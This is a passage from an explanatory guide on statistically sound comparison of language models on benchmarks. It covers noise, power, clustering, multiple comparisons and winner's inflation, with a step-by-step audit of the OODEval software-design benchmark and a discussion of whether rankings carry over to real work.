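Wang measured the noise in comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The firm's figures of 3.4 and 3.2 fit this pattern well. A reader can therefore make a reasonable guess at the noise in a comparison from just the benchmark's size and one model's accuracy.

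The rule also predicts that two models with the same accuracy p will typically disagree on about p(1 − p) of the items, which is 25% at 50% accuracy and 9% at 90%.

Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in the paired comparisons. Models with similar overall scores tend to find the same items hard, so pairing cancels much of the data noise and leaves the randomness in the answers. Averaging several answers per item then helps a lot. Wang estimates the gap that two typical models would need for significance on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, when one of them scores about 50%:

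| Analysis | Gap needed, in points |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per item | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 |

The firm could therefore learn more from its 200 requests by running each one several times and averaging the results. But that average estimates how often a single answer is right. If the firm planned to take the most common of many answers, a model that is right 60% of the time on every request could do as well as one that is right 90% of the time, because both would end up near 100%.

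Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers. The rule of thumb fails on multiple-choice tests when models do little better than guessing, and it doesn't account for items that share a source.

### How many items a test needs

Power is the chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size. For 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, with one answer per item, a version of Miller's formula gives the number of items:

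n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − g²) / g²

Here g is the true gap and d is the share of items on which the models disagree. Detecting a 3-point gap when they disagree on 20% of the items takes about 1,700 items:

n = 7.85 · (0.20 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,740

| True gap | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 25% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 2,170 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 780 |
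| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 190 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many items. Because the models disagree on 24% of the firm's requests, the firm would need just over 500 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point gap. With its current 200, it can reliably detect only gaps of more than about 9 points.

When a test has too few items, collecting several answers per item can partly make up for this. In Miller's example of a 198-item test, taking ten answers per item instead of one reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7.5.

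### Items that share a source

All these formulas assume that the items are independent. If groups of items share a source, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. Suppose the firm's 200 requests came from 20 databases, ten from each, and A's lead over B had a correlation of 0.1 between requests from the same database. The design effect would be 1.9, which would raise the paired standard error from 3.4 to 4.7 points. The 200 requests would give about the same precision as 105 independent ones.

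Researchers can also estimate the standard error directly from the results, with a formula that Miller takes from the social sciences:

SE(clustered) = (1/n) · √(Σ over sources (Σ within source (xᵢ − x̄))²)

Here xᵢ is the difference between the two models' scores on item i, and x̄ is the average difference. If A's advantages are concentrated in a few databases, the inner sums become large and so does the standard error.

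Miller found that correcting for clustering tripled the standard error of Anthropic models' individual scores on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which translates each question into several languages, but rose by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. The effect on the gap between two models may be smaller, since pairing cancels any difficulty they share. Repeated answers to the same item are also a cluster, so five answers to each of 200 requests aren't 1,000 independent results.

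*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that a test with few sources can be misleading. GSM-Symbolic produces many variants of the same mathematics problem by changing details in a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 of these problems and scored one small model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

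Clustered methods need a reasonable number of sources, because they estimate the variation between sources from those in the test. Qiu also drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. When the tasks came from two repositories, a 95% interval that allowed for clustering contained the true score only 53% of the time, and when they came from one, it never did. Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from earlier results and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage back to about 95% in these cases. For the firm, spreading the requests over more databases would be simpler.

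### Many models and many comparisons

Twelve models make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. If all twelve were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce 3.3 false alarms on average.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs. At least one pair looked significantly different in 19% of the simulations. The figure would have been 26% if the tests were independent, but tests that share a model tend to give false positives in the same simulations.

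Holm's method is a common correction. It uses the p-value for each pair of models, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/66, the next below 0.05/65, and so on until one fails. A gap must reach about 3.4 standard errors to pass the first step. If A and B were two of the twelve models, A would need a lead of almost 12 points.

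Researchers can avoid much of this correction by naming their comparisons in advance. If they plan to test four matched pairs and test nothing else, they have to correct for only four comparisons.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to nine models' published MMLU scores, which range from 69.4% to 89.9%. MMLU has 14,042 questions, far more than most benchmarks. Even so, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs:

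| Higher-ranked model | Next model | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 |

The three gaps narrowly failed the corrected test, each with a p-value of 0.065. They are between 2.2 and 2.4 unpaired standard errors, which is enough to pass an uncorrected test. Only the models' total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test would probably be more sensitive, so he treats three as an upper limit on the number of gaps that fail. The five significant gaps aren't necessarily due to the models, since the table doesn't show whether every score came from the same test set-up.

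Mandujano Reyes had item-by-item results for six models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. The top model led the next two by 1.3 and 2.0 points, which is too little to distinguish from noise given a typical paired standard error of about 1.3 points.

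One of the three surviving differences was not significant in a second, equally defensible analysis, where its p-value was 0.0034 and the threshold was 0.0033. A result this close to the threshold is better described as uncertain than as significant or not significant.

### Why the winner's score is too high

A model usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the items happened to suit it. Suppose twelve models all have a true accuracy of 65% and take the same 200 items. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, as Wang's rule of thumb implies, the highest score will average about 69%. Choosing the best of many prompts inflates a score in the same way.

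In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this inflation on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random subset of the items, ranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. They then scaled the excess down, because a full benchmark is less noisy than a subset.

The top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than 1 point on seven of the benchmarks. The largest error was on a benchmark with 50 items and 81 models. To check the method, the team picked winners on one half of each benchmark and scored them on the other half. The winners' scores fell by an average of 2.4 points, and the correction reduced this error to 0.7 points.

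On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 systems tied for first place with 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. That 0.9-point reduction is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record during 2025. Xu and colleagues place 13 systems in a leading group whose order they can't determine from the data. A stricter standard of certainty expands the group to 29.

When every model is tested on the same items, the top scorer is the best guess at which model is best. But its score tends to be inflated, because picking the highest score favours models that got lucky on those items. This matters when a firm wants to know how well the model will perform, or whether it beats a system already in use. The easiest solution is to test the winner again on new requests. A larger benchmark also helps, but halving the inflation takes about four times as many items.

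### Mixed models

A mixed model analyses all the models and items together. A common version is:

log-odds of a right answer = overall level + model + source + item

The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct answer. The model term is the one we want to estimate. The source and item terms are random effects, meaning the analysis treats each source and item as a draw from a larger population.

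This approach handles clusters, repeated answers and missing results in one analysis. Keller and colleagues applied it to 22 models on three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages but had narrower intervals.

It also shows where the noise comes from. The models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Their results varied more from question to question on the task about small tables, but more between repeated answers to the same question on the task about logical fallacies. A tester with limited money should therefore add questions to the table task and collect more answers to each question on the fallacy task.

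The extra precision depends on assumptions. The usual version assumes that item effects follow a bell curve and that an item that is hard for one model is equally hard for the others. The second assumption is doubtful when comparing a code model with a general one, because some items may be easier for the code model for reasons unrelated to its overall ability. A researcher can add a term for this, but estimating it takes more data.

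Leaving out a term can also waste data. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a mixed model with a term for each subject but none for each question. A typical standard error for a gap was 1.57 points, barely smaller than in an unpaired analysis. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30.

Bayesian versions start from a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends them for tests with several levels, such as questions within tasks within subjects. The method pulls each estimate towards its group's average, most strongly where there is little data. This makes the estimates more stable, but it can hide a model that really is unusual.

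Luettgau and colleagues say that such an analysis needs no correction for multiple comparisons, while Mandujano Reyes applies one to a mixed model. They differ because the analysis Luettgau and colleagues describe pulls the language models' estimates toward each other, which makes large false gaps less likely. Mandujano Reyes pools only the questions and subjects and estimates each language model separately, so the correction is still necessary.

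### Tests with fewer than 100 items

The formula with 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With few items, the intervals are too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 items in which 95% intervals for a single score contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model's accuracy were certainly 100%.

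Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a Bayesian interval. In the Bayesian method, if all accuracies are considered equally likely beforehand, the true accuracy has a Beta(c + 1, w + 1) distribution after c right answers and w wrong ones. For 20 right answers out of 20, the lower limit is about 84% with either method.

An exact sign test can compare two models on a small test using only the number of items that each model alone solved. A split of 6 to 0 or 8 to 1 is significant at the 5% level, while 5 to 0 is not. If two models disagree on ten of 50 items, one of them has to win at least nine of the ten for the difference to be significant, a lead of at least 16 percentage points. Bowyer and colleagues provide a Bayesian interval for the gap between two models. Ordinary and bootstrap intervals for paired results were too narrow on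 small tests.

A test of this size can rule out a poor candidate but will rarely separate two good ones. If new items are expensive, as when experts must write them, the tester can collect several answers per item. The tester can also use a Bayesian model to include results from related tests. Luettgau and colleagues recommend their Bayesian model even for tests with fewer than 20 results, although with so little data the choice of prior can affect the conclusion.

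### When the claim is about a kind of model

The firm is choosing between two particular models, so only the test items and the models' answers are samples. A claim that code models are better than general ones also covers models nobody tested, including future ones. For that claim, the tested models are a sample too, so their number limits what the study can show.

Suppose a study compares J matched pairs on n items each. The variance of the average gap is:

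variance = τ² / J + s² / (nJ)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true gap across pairs, and s² is the variance of the difference between two models on a single item. Adding items shrinks only the second term.

If τ is 4 points and the models disagree on 20% of the items, testing three pairs on 10,000 items each gives a standard error of 2.3 points, while testing twelve pairs on only 500 items each gives 1.3 points. The 95% intervals differ even more, at about ±10 points for three pairs and ±2.8 for twelve, because the estimate of τ is unreliable with few pairs and the multiplier therefore has to be larger than 1.96.

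In each of Ghaleb's three Qwen2.5 pairs, the gap in similarity was significant on its own. But if we treat the pairs as the sample, code models lead by an average of 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to +0.053, so we can't tell from these data which kind is better. A rise in scores over three model sizes is also weak evidence, because it too rests on so few models.

*GYROval (2026)*, a benchmark of cultural values, warns that even with 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate have a rate of 8 to 12%.

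Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar limit in tests of AI agents. An agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. They estimated the reliability of rankings from 22 benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models, because changing the scaffold could change the order of the models, and most of the leaderboards they examined in detail had used only two or three scaffolds. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1.

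## Checking a published comparison of 29 models step by step

Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *OODEval*, tested 29 models on software design. They concluded that larger, code-specialised and instruction-tuned models do better, while reasoning models have no clear advantage. The paper covers most of the contrasts discussed so far and gives enough detail to check each conclusion.

### The task

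Object-oriented programs consist of classes, which group data with the operations that use it. A library's program might have a Book class with a title (an attribute), an operation for lending the book (a method) and a relationship that links each book to a borrower. A class diagram shows this design before anyone writes the program. In OODEval, a model reads a description, usually a few hundred words long, of what the software must do. It then writes a class diagram in PlantUML, a text format that software can turn into a drawing.

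The benchmark has 50 tasks from GitHub, academic papers and university courses. Three researchers corrected the reference diagrams, which contain eight classes on average. All 29 models received the same prompt, without solved examples, and answered each task five times at temperature 0.2, producing 7,250 outputs.

To limit contamination, the team set out to use only material from 2025 onwards, because the paper puts the models' latest training cutoff in 2024. Twenty of the benchmark's tasks may break this rule. They come from the academic literature, and the only earlier public set of complete designs that the paper identifies also has 20 tasks and dates from 2024. If these are the same tasks, some models may have seen them in training, although the corrections to the diagrams would make memorised answers less useful.

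### What the CLUE score rewards

The main score, CLUE, measures how closely a model's diagram matches the reference. A program pairs the classes in the two diagrams in whatever way gives the highest total similarity, so "Tutor" can match "Teacher". If the reference has n classes, then:

class score = (sum of the similarities of the pairs) / n

The program scores relationships in a similar way and combines the two results:

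CLUE = 0.81 · class score + 0.19 · relationship score

A missing class adds nothing to the sum, but extra classes don't lower it, so a model that writes 20 classes where eight would do gets more chances to match the reference.

Class names make up 79% of the similarity between two classes, attributes 10% and methods 11%. The relationship score also depends partly on the classes at each end of the relationship, so class names carry about 73% of CLUE's total weight. This means CLUE mostly measures whether a model found the right classes. For instance, Gemma 3 12B outranks StarCoder2-15B (0.840 against 0.815) despite scoring much lower on methods (0.607 against 0.776).

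The team validated CLUE on 940 undergraduate diagrams that instructors had already graded. CLUE's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the grades, compared with 0.39 for BLEU, a standard measure of text overlap. The team chose CLUE's weights to maximise such correlations on 751 of the diagrams, but the correlation was just as high (0.62) on the 189 they held back.

A correlation of 0.59 means that CLUE accounts for about 35% of the variation in grades. The student diagrams cover only four of the 50 tasks, and the held-back diagrams come from the same four. They are weak evidence of how well CLUE ranks language models, whose diagrams may contain different kinds of errors. *Toward Automated UML Diagram Assessment* reports correlations above 0.76 between two language models' grades and those of teaching assistants on 92 student submissions. The two papers' correlations aren't directly comparable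 because they come from different diagrams and grading schemes, but a language model could provide a second set of grades.

### What the ± figures mean

The results table doesn't define the ± figure it gives with every score, but readers can work out its meaning from one entry. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score for valid PlantUML is 0.996 ± 0.001, which means 249 of its 250 outputs were valid. The one invalid output gives it a score of 0.8 on one task and 1 on the other 49. Across tasks, those scores have a standard deviation of 0.028, a standard error of 0.004 and a variance of 0.0008. Only the variance rounds to 0.001, so the ± figure is the variance across tasks.

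If the ± figures are variances, dividing one by the 50 tasks and taking the square root gives the standard error. For the top model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with a CLUE score of 0.864 ± 0.019, that is:

√(0.019 / 50) ≈ 0.02

A reader who mistook the variance of 0.019 for a standard deviation would calculate a standard error of 0.003 and find significant differences throughout the top ten. Mistaking it for a standard error would give nearly the right answer, but only because a variance close to 1/50 happens to produce a standard error of about the same size when there are 50 tasks.

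The top ten models score between 0.864 and 0.810. By Wang's rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a gap should also be about 0.02, although Wang derived the rule from tests with right and wrong answers. The gap between first and tenth place would then be about 2.7 standard errors, too small to be statistically significant after correcting for all 45 pairs among the ten models.

Qwen3-Coder-30B leads DeepSeek-R1 by 0.001, so Xiao and colleagues' claim that it surpasses the other models isn't clearly supported. Gemma 3 4B's lead over GPT-4o-mini, which they also highlight, is only 0.007. The practical point still partly holds, because Gemma is small enough to run on an ordinary computer and scored about as well as a commercial model.

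Testing the models on new tasks would help settle their ranking. *From What to How* (2026) presents DesBench, which has 30 Java projects and includes object-oriented modelling.

### Separating invalid diagrams from poor designs

A model can lose points because its design is poor or because its output isn't valid PlantUML. If invalid outputs score zero, which fits the published figures, then:

CLUE = share of valid outputs × average CLUE of valid outputs

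Dividing a model's CLUE score by its share of valid outputs gives a rough measure of design quality. This can overstate the design quality of a model that fails mostly on hard tasks, because its valid diagrams then come mostly from easier tasks. Each row below lists the figures in the same order as the models' names.

| Models compared | Property | Valid outputs | CLUE | CLUE of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
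| Llama 2 7B, CodeLlama 7B | Code | 4.8%, 86.4% | 0.022, 0.604 | 0.46, 0.70 |
| Llama 2 13B, CodeLlama 13B | Code | 45.2%, 93.2% | 0.282, 0.685 | 0.62, 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-Coder-30B | Code | 93.6%, 98.0% | 0.787, 0.864 | 0.84, 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 100%, 72.0% | 0.814, 0.575 | 0.81, 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 99.6%, 87.2% | 0.840, 0.716 | 0.84, 0.82 |
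| Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 100%, 93.6% | 0.843, 0.787 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 97.2%, 100% | 0.854, 0.863 | 0.88, 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base and instruction-tuned | Instruction tuning | 39.2%, 100% | 0.261, 0.814 | 0.67, 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Size | 84.4%, 98.4% | 0.735, 0.850 | 0.87, 0.86 |

Much of the apparent difference in design ability reflects how often the models produced a usable file. The full CLUE score matters to an engineer who wants a diagram at the first attempt, but the last column is more useful for explaining why one kind of model beat another.

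### Code specialisation

The Llama pairs are well matched because Code Llama started from Llama 2's weights. Much of the 0.58 gap at 7B comes from invalid output, as Llama 2 7B produced only 12 valid diagrams in 250 attempts. It is a base model with little training on code, and the prompt included no example of PlantUML. Among valid outputs, the gap shrinks to about 0.24 at 7B and 0.11 at 13B. Code training clearly helped Llama 2 write PlantUML, but it is harder to tell how much it improved the designs, particularly at 7B, where Llama 2 has only those 12 diagrams to compare.

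The Qwen pair involves newer models, but it is badly matched. Qwen3-32B is a dense model with 32.8 billion parameters, according to Fireworks AI's *Qwen3 32B* (2025). Qwen3-Coder-30B is a mixture of experts that Qwen lists at 30.5 billion parameters, of which only 3.3 billion are active. The Coder model also came out three months later and has no reasoning mode, whereas Qwen3-32B reasons by default. Xiao and colleagues use Qwen3-32B as the general model in this comparison and as a reasoning model in the next one. If a fault in the test hurt Qwen3-32B's reasoning, it would also make code specialisation look better.

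Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 is a closer match. It is a general model without reasoning that has the same nominal size and also activates about 3 billion parameters. Running it on the benchmark would mean generating 250 outputs.

Of the 29 models, the 11 code-specialised ones average 0.690 and the other 18 average 0.689. The models also differ in size, age and instruction tuning, so these averages can't be used to judge the effect of code training, but they show that picking a model for its code label wouldn't have helped on this test. Code training can also cause mistakes. In the team's review of outputs, CodeLlama most often wrote program code where the task called for a diagram.

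### Reasoning

Three of the four reasoning comparisons set a Qwen3 model against a Gemma 3 model. These families come from different developers, so the pairs couldn't isolate the effect of reasoning even if everything had run perfectly. Xiao and colleagues recognise this and call the result "preliminary observations", but omit that caution when they summarise their findings.

The token limits may also have stopped Qwen3 from finishing. The team capped outputs at 2,048 tokens and the whole context, including the prompt, at 4,096, though a later passage gives the output cap as 4,096. The team chose the cap to avoid truncation, and it looks ample for direct answers, since a diagram with eight classes probably takes 500 to 700 tokens. But Qwen3-32B reasons by default, according to its Hugging Face page, and Chutes, a company that hosts the model, warns that this reasoning counts towards the output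 limit. The reasoning could therefore leave no room for the diagram.

The results fit this suspicion. Qwen3-8B failed to produce valid PlantUML in 28% of attempts, while the Gemma model paired with it never failed. Among valid outputs, the two families score almost the same at every size.

Other explanations fit too. Qwen3-8B's Hugging Face page recommends a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning, and the team used 0.2, which may have made repetition more likely. The program that extracts the diagram looks for an opening and a closing marker, so it might have picked up an unfinished draft from the reasoning text. Qwen3-8B may also just be worse at PlantUML. The team doesn't report in its implementation details whether it left reasoning on. DeepSeek-R1, which certainly reasons, produced valid PlantUML every time, but the team ran it through an online service that may have applied the limit differently.

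The prompt's ban on "any analysis, explanations, or irrelevant content" is a less likely cause, since Qwen3 kept reasoning after a similar instruction in the study of "some" and "or". If anything, the ban may have hurt Gemma 3's performance more.

Output logs could show whether responses were truncated. Xiao and colleagues reviewed a random 10% of outputs but skipped those with no diagram to extract, where truncated reasoning would appear. Those outputs made up about 7% of the total and came from 11 models. The team has released its data, code and results. If the release includes the full responses, anyone could count how many Qwen3 outputs reached the limit or contained unfinished reasoning.

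A better test of reasoning itself would take little work. Users can switch Qwen3's reasoning on or off with a short command in the prompt, so one model could run all 50 tasks both ways with a higher cap.

The DeepSeek pair is closer than the others, but R1's lead of 0.009 is well within the noise. The paper also mislabels GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as reasoning models. Neither appears in the four pairs, so this doesn't affect the conclusion.

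### Instruction tuning and size

Xiao and colleagues write that instruction tuning helped in all six pairs they tested, but in their table CodeLlama 7B scored 0.604 as a base model and 0.603 after tuning. The difference is negligible, but it means tuning helped in five of the six pairs, which came from only two model families. The largest gain, for Gemma 3 4B, came mainly from producing more valid outputs. The team tried to help the base models by ending the prompt with a marker for the response, but a solved example would probably have helped more.

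The evidence on size is stronger. The paper compares models of different sizes within eight groups, and the largest model beats the smallest in every group. If size had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. Some groups are related, such as the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, so it is safer to count five separate families, which makes the chance 1 in 32.

The team points out CodeLlama as the exception. The base model's score fell from 0.685 at 13B to 0.666 at 34B, and the tuned model's fell from 0.745 to 0.712. Each drop is about one unpaired standard error or less, so neither is good evidence that the larger model is worse.

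Much of the advantage of larger models may come from making fewer format errors. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.115 higher than the 8B model overall, but among valid outputs the 8B model scored the same or slightly higher. A repair step like the one Ghaleb used for configuration files might let someone use the smaller model.

### The comparison with students

According to the abstract, the best models approach the level of the average undergraduate. The students' diagrams cover four tasks, three of which are classed as hard in the benchmark. The paper doesn't make clear whether the models' scores come from those four tasks or all 50. If they come from all 50, the students faced a harder test than the models.

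Xiao and colleagues also report that the best students scored above 99%, far ahead of the best models. This compares the highest scores among 940 individual submissions with the models' average scores. A fairer comparison would match the best student submissions with each model's best diagram, or the models' averages with the average of students who did well across several tasks.

### The audit in one table

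Several of these checks need only the released results. The others require a few hundred new outputs or some of an instructor's time.

| Claim | Evidence | Rival explanation | Cheapest further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B is the best of the 29 | Highest CLUE score, by 0.001 | Chance, since the top ten lie within 0.054 on 50 tasks | Compare the models task by task in the released results |
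| CLUE reflects design quality | Correlation of 0.59 with grades for student diagrams | CLUE mainly rewards matching class names and ignores clutter | Have instructors grade 100 of the models' diagrams blind |
| Code specialisation helps | The code model won all three pairs | Llama 2 rarely wrote valid PlantUML, and the Qwen models differ in reasoning, architecture and age | Run Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 on the 50 tasks |
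| Reasoning brings no clear advantage | Gemma 3 beat Qwen3 three times, and DeepSeek's two models nearly tied | The output cap cut off Qwen3's reasoning, or Gemma 3 is better for other reasons | Check the logs for unfinished reasoning, then run Qwen3 with reasoning on and off under a higher cap |
| Instruction tuning helps | The tuned model won five of six pairs | Base models didn't know what form of answer to give | Add one solved example to the prompt |
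| Larger models do better | The largest model beat the smallest in all eight groups | Larger models mainly make fewer format errors | Let each model correct an invalid diagram once |
| The best models approach the average student | Similar CLUE scores | The students may have faced harder tasks | Rescore the models on the students' four tasks |

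## From a benchmark result to a choice of model

Even if the firm that wants database queries has tested every model on the same 200 requests, with suitable settings and a working scorer, it still has to decide how well the results predict performance on its future work.

### What one benchmark can support

A sound benchmark can rule out models that are far behind. On 200 items, a model that trails the leader by 20 points is almost certainly worse at this kind of item. The firm should still read some of the model's failed answers before dropping it, because a formatting fault can lower a score by that much too. The models near the top form a shortlist. The benchmark also ranks the tested versions on items of this kind, under these conditions, wherever the gaps between their scores are larger than the noise.

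Some common conclusions need more evidence than that:

- "Code models are better at this." A claim about a whole kind of model needs several matched pairs.
- "The winner will also be best at our other tasks." This needs results on those tasks.
- "The winner is reliable." A score of 80% could come from a model that always gets the same 80% of items right, or from one that gets every item right 80% of the time. The chance of five right answers in a row to a typical item would be 80% for the first and 33% for the second.
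- "The next version will be at least as good." Nobody has tested it.

Rare but serious errors are especially hard to rule out. If none of the 200 queries does serious damage, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (3 divided by the number of queries). Over 100,000 requests, that would be about 1,500 damaging queries.

### The case that rankings carry over

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for those in different fields.

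In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with about 23% of the table filled in. They found that two numbers per model and two per benchmark capture most of the pattern:

logit(score) ≈ a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

The a's belong to the model and the b's to the benchmark, and the logit is the log-odds of the score. With five well-chosen benchmarks, the method predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. It also ordered 92.1% of model pairs correctly, allowing a five-point margin on the true scores.

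Predicted scores are accurate enough to draw up a shortlist, but they may not be accurate enough to choose from it, because the models on it are often less than five points apart. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that a predicted score can't show where a model fails.

Epoch AI goes a step further and combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI's *Overview* presents as a measure of general capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

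expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. Because α is always positive, a model with a higher C has a higher expected score on every benchmark. Under this formula, any reversal in two models' ranking between benchmarks is therefore noise.

Some reversals in ranking look real. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for fields such as mathematics and software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software. Gaps that small may be within the margin of error. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found a similar pattern with the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which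 came first on their benchmark of 206 professional tasks but did badly on its software engineering tasks.

### The case against

Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational ASSIST*, found a much starker reversal between two closely related tasks. Their dataset, FoundationalASSIST, holds 1.7 million answers by 5,000 students to school mathematics problems. They used these answers to calculate each problem's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how well it separates strong students from weak ones. They showed four models 10,000 pairs of problems and asked which problem was harder, or which was more discriminating.

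| Model | Picked the harder problem | Picked the more discriminating problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.6% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct | 63.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking | 63.7% | 46.9% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The second ranking reverses the first. Someone who chose GPT-OSS-120B to design exams because it was the best of the four at judging difficulty would have picked the worst at judging discrimination.

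The discrimination scores below 50% suggest that spotting the harder problem and spotting the more discriminating one are connected, although Worden and colleagues conclude that success at one task doesn't predict success at the other. They suspect that the models pick the harder problem as the more discriminating one, when the easier one often discriminates better. If so, the model best at spotting the harder problem would make this mistake most consistently. Reversing every answer from GPT-OSS-120B would score up to 68.9% on discrimination, higher than any model in the table. The prompt printed in the paper doesn't define "more discriminating", so adding a one-sentence definition might change the ranking.

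Four models are also very few, but larger comparisons found weak agreement between benchmark rankings too. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) ranked ten models by how well they scored the severity of software vulnerabilities in two cybersecurity benchmarks. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was only 0.29, and some models moved by as many as five places. For the benchmarks' tasks on identifying attackers, τ was 0.24.

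A change of language can be enough to change how models rank. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026), 7 of 15 pairs of models swapped places between languages on the same judging task. GPT-4o beat GPT-5.4 by about 36 points in English and lost to it by 11 in Spanish. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared how 29 models ranked on exams originally written in a language and on MMLU translated into that language. The rankings agreed closely for a Swedish school exam (τ of 0.89) but much less for a test of facts about Sweden (0.51).

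Even close agreement may reflect only that strong models are good at most things. To test for this, Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, asked whether scores on four commonsense benchmarks improved predictions of 23 models' results on eight related tasks, after accounting for model size and scores on unrelated benchmarks. The commonsense scores helped most with two tasks, tracking false beliefs and judging whether a story is physically plausible, and helped little with sarcasm. Some tasks had fewer than 100 items, so noise probably hid part of the relationship.

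### Why a shortlist is harder to rank than the whole field

Much of the disagreement arises because each side compares different models. Epoch AI points out that correlations look higher when the models span many years. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

A buyer has usually discarded the weak models already. If two benchmarks have a correlation of r across all models, and the shortlist has only a fraction k of the original spread in scores, then the correlation within the shortlist is roughly:

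r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

With r = 0.73 and k = 0.3, r′ is about 0.31. Two benchmarks that rank about 76% of model pairs in the same order across the whole field would then do so for only about 60% of pairs within the shortlist, where chance alone would give 50%. The firm can trust public rankings to find good candidates, but it needs its own test to choose between them.

The same problem affects Dartmouth's *AI Model Benchmark Comparison* (2026), a guide for the college's staff and students. It compares two models that Dartmouth runs on its own machines, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemma 4 31B. Dartmouth had no suitable mathematics benchmark with scores for both, so it used GPQA Diamond, a science test on which Gemma leads by 84.3% to 80.1%. That lead is about eight of the test's 198 questions, and it is in science rather than mathematics. The guide ends with better advice, which is to narrow the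 field and then test the remaining models on the actual work.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Several recent tests use tasks taken from people's jobs, and they give some idea of how well ordinary benchmark scores predict usefulness. These scores often rank models in roughly the right order, but they are a poor guide to how much work a model can do.

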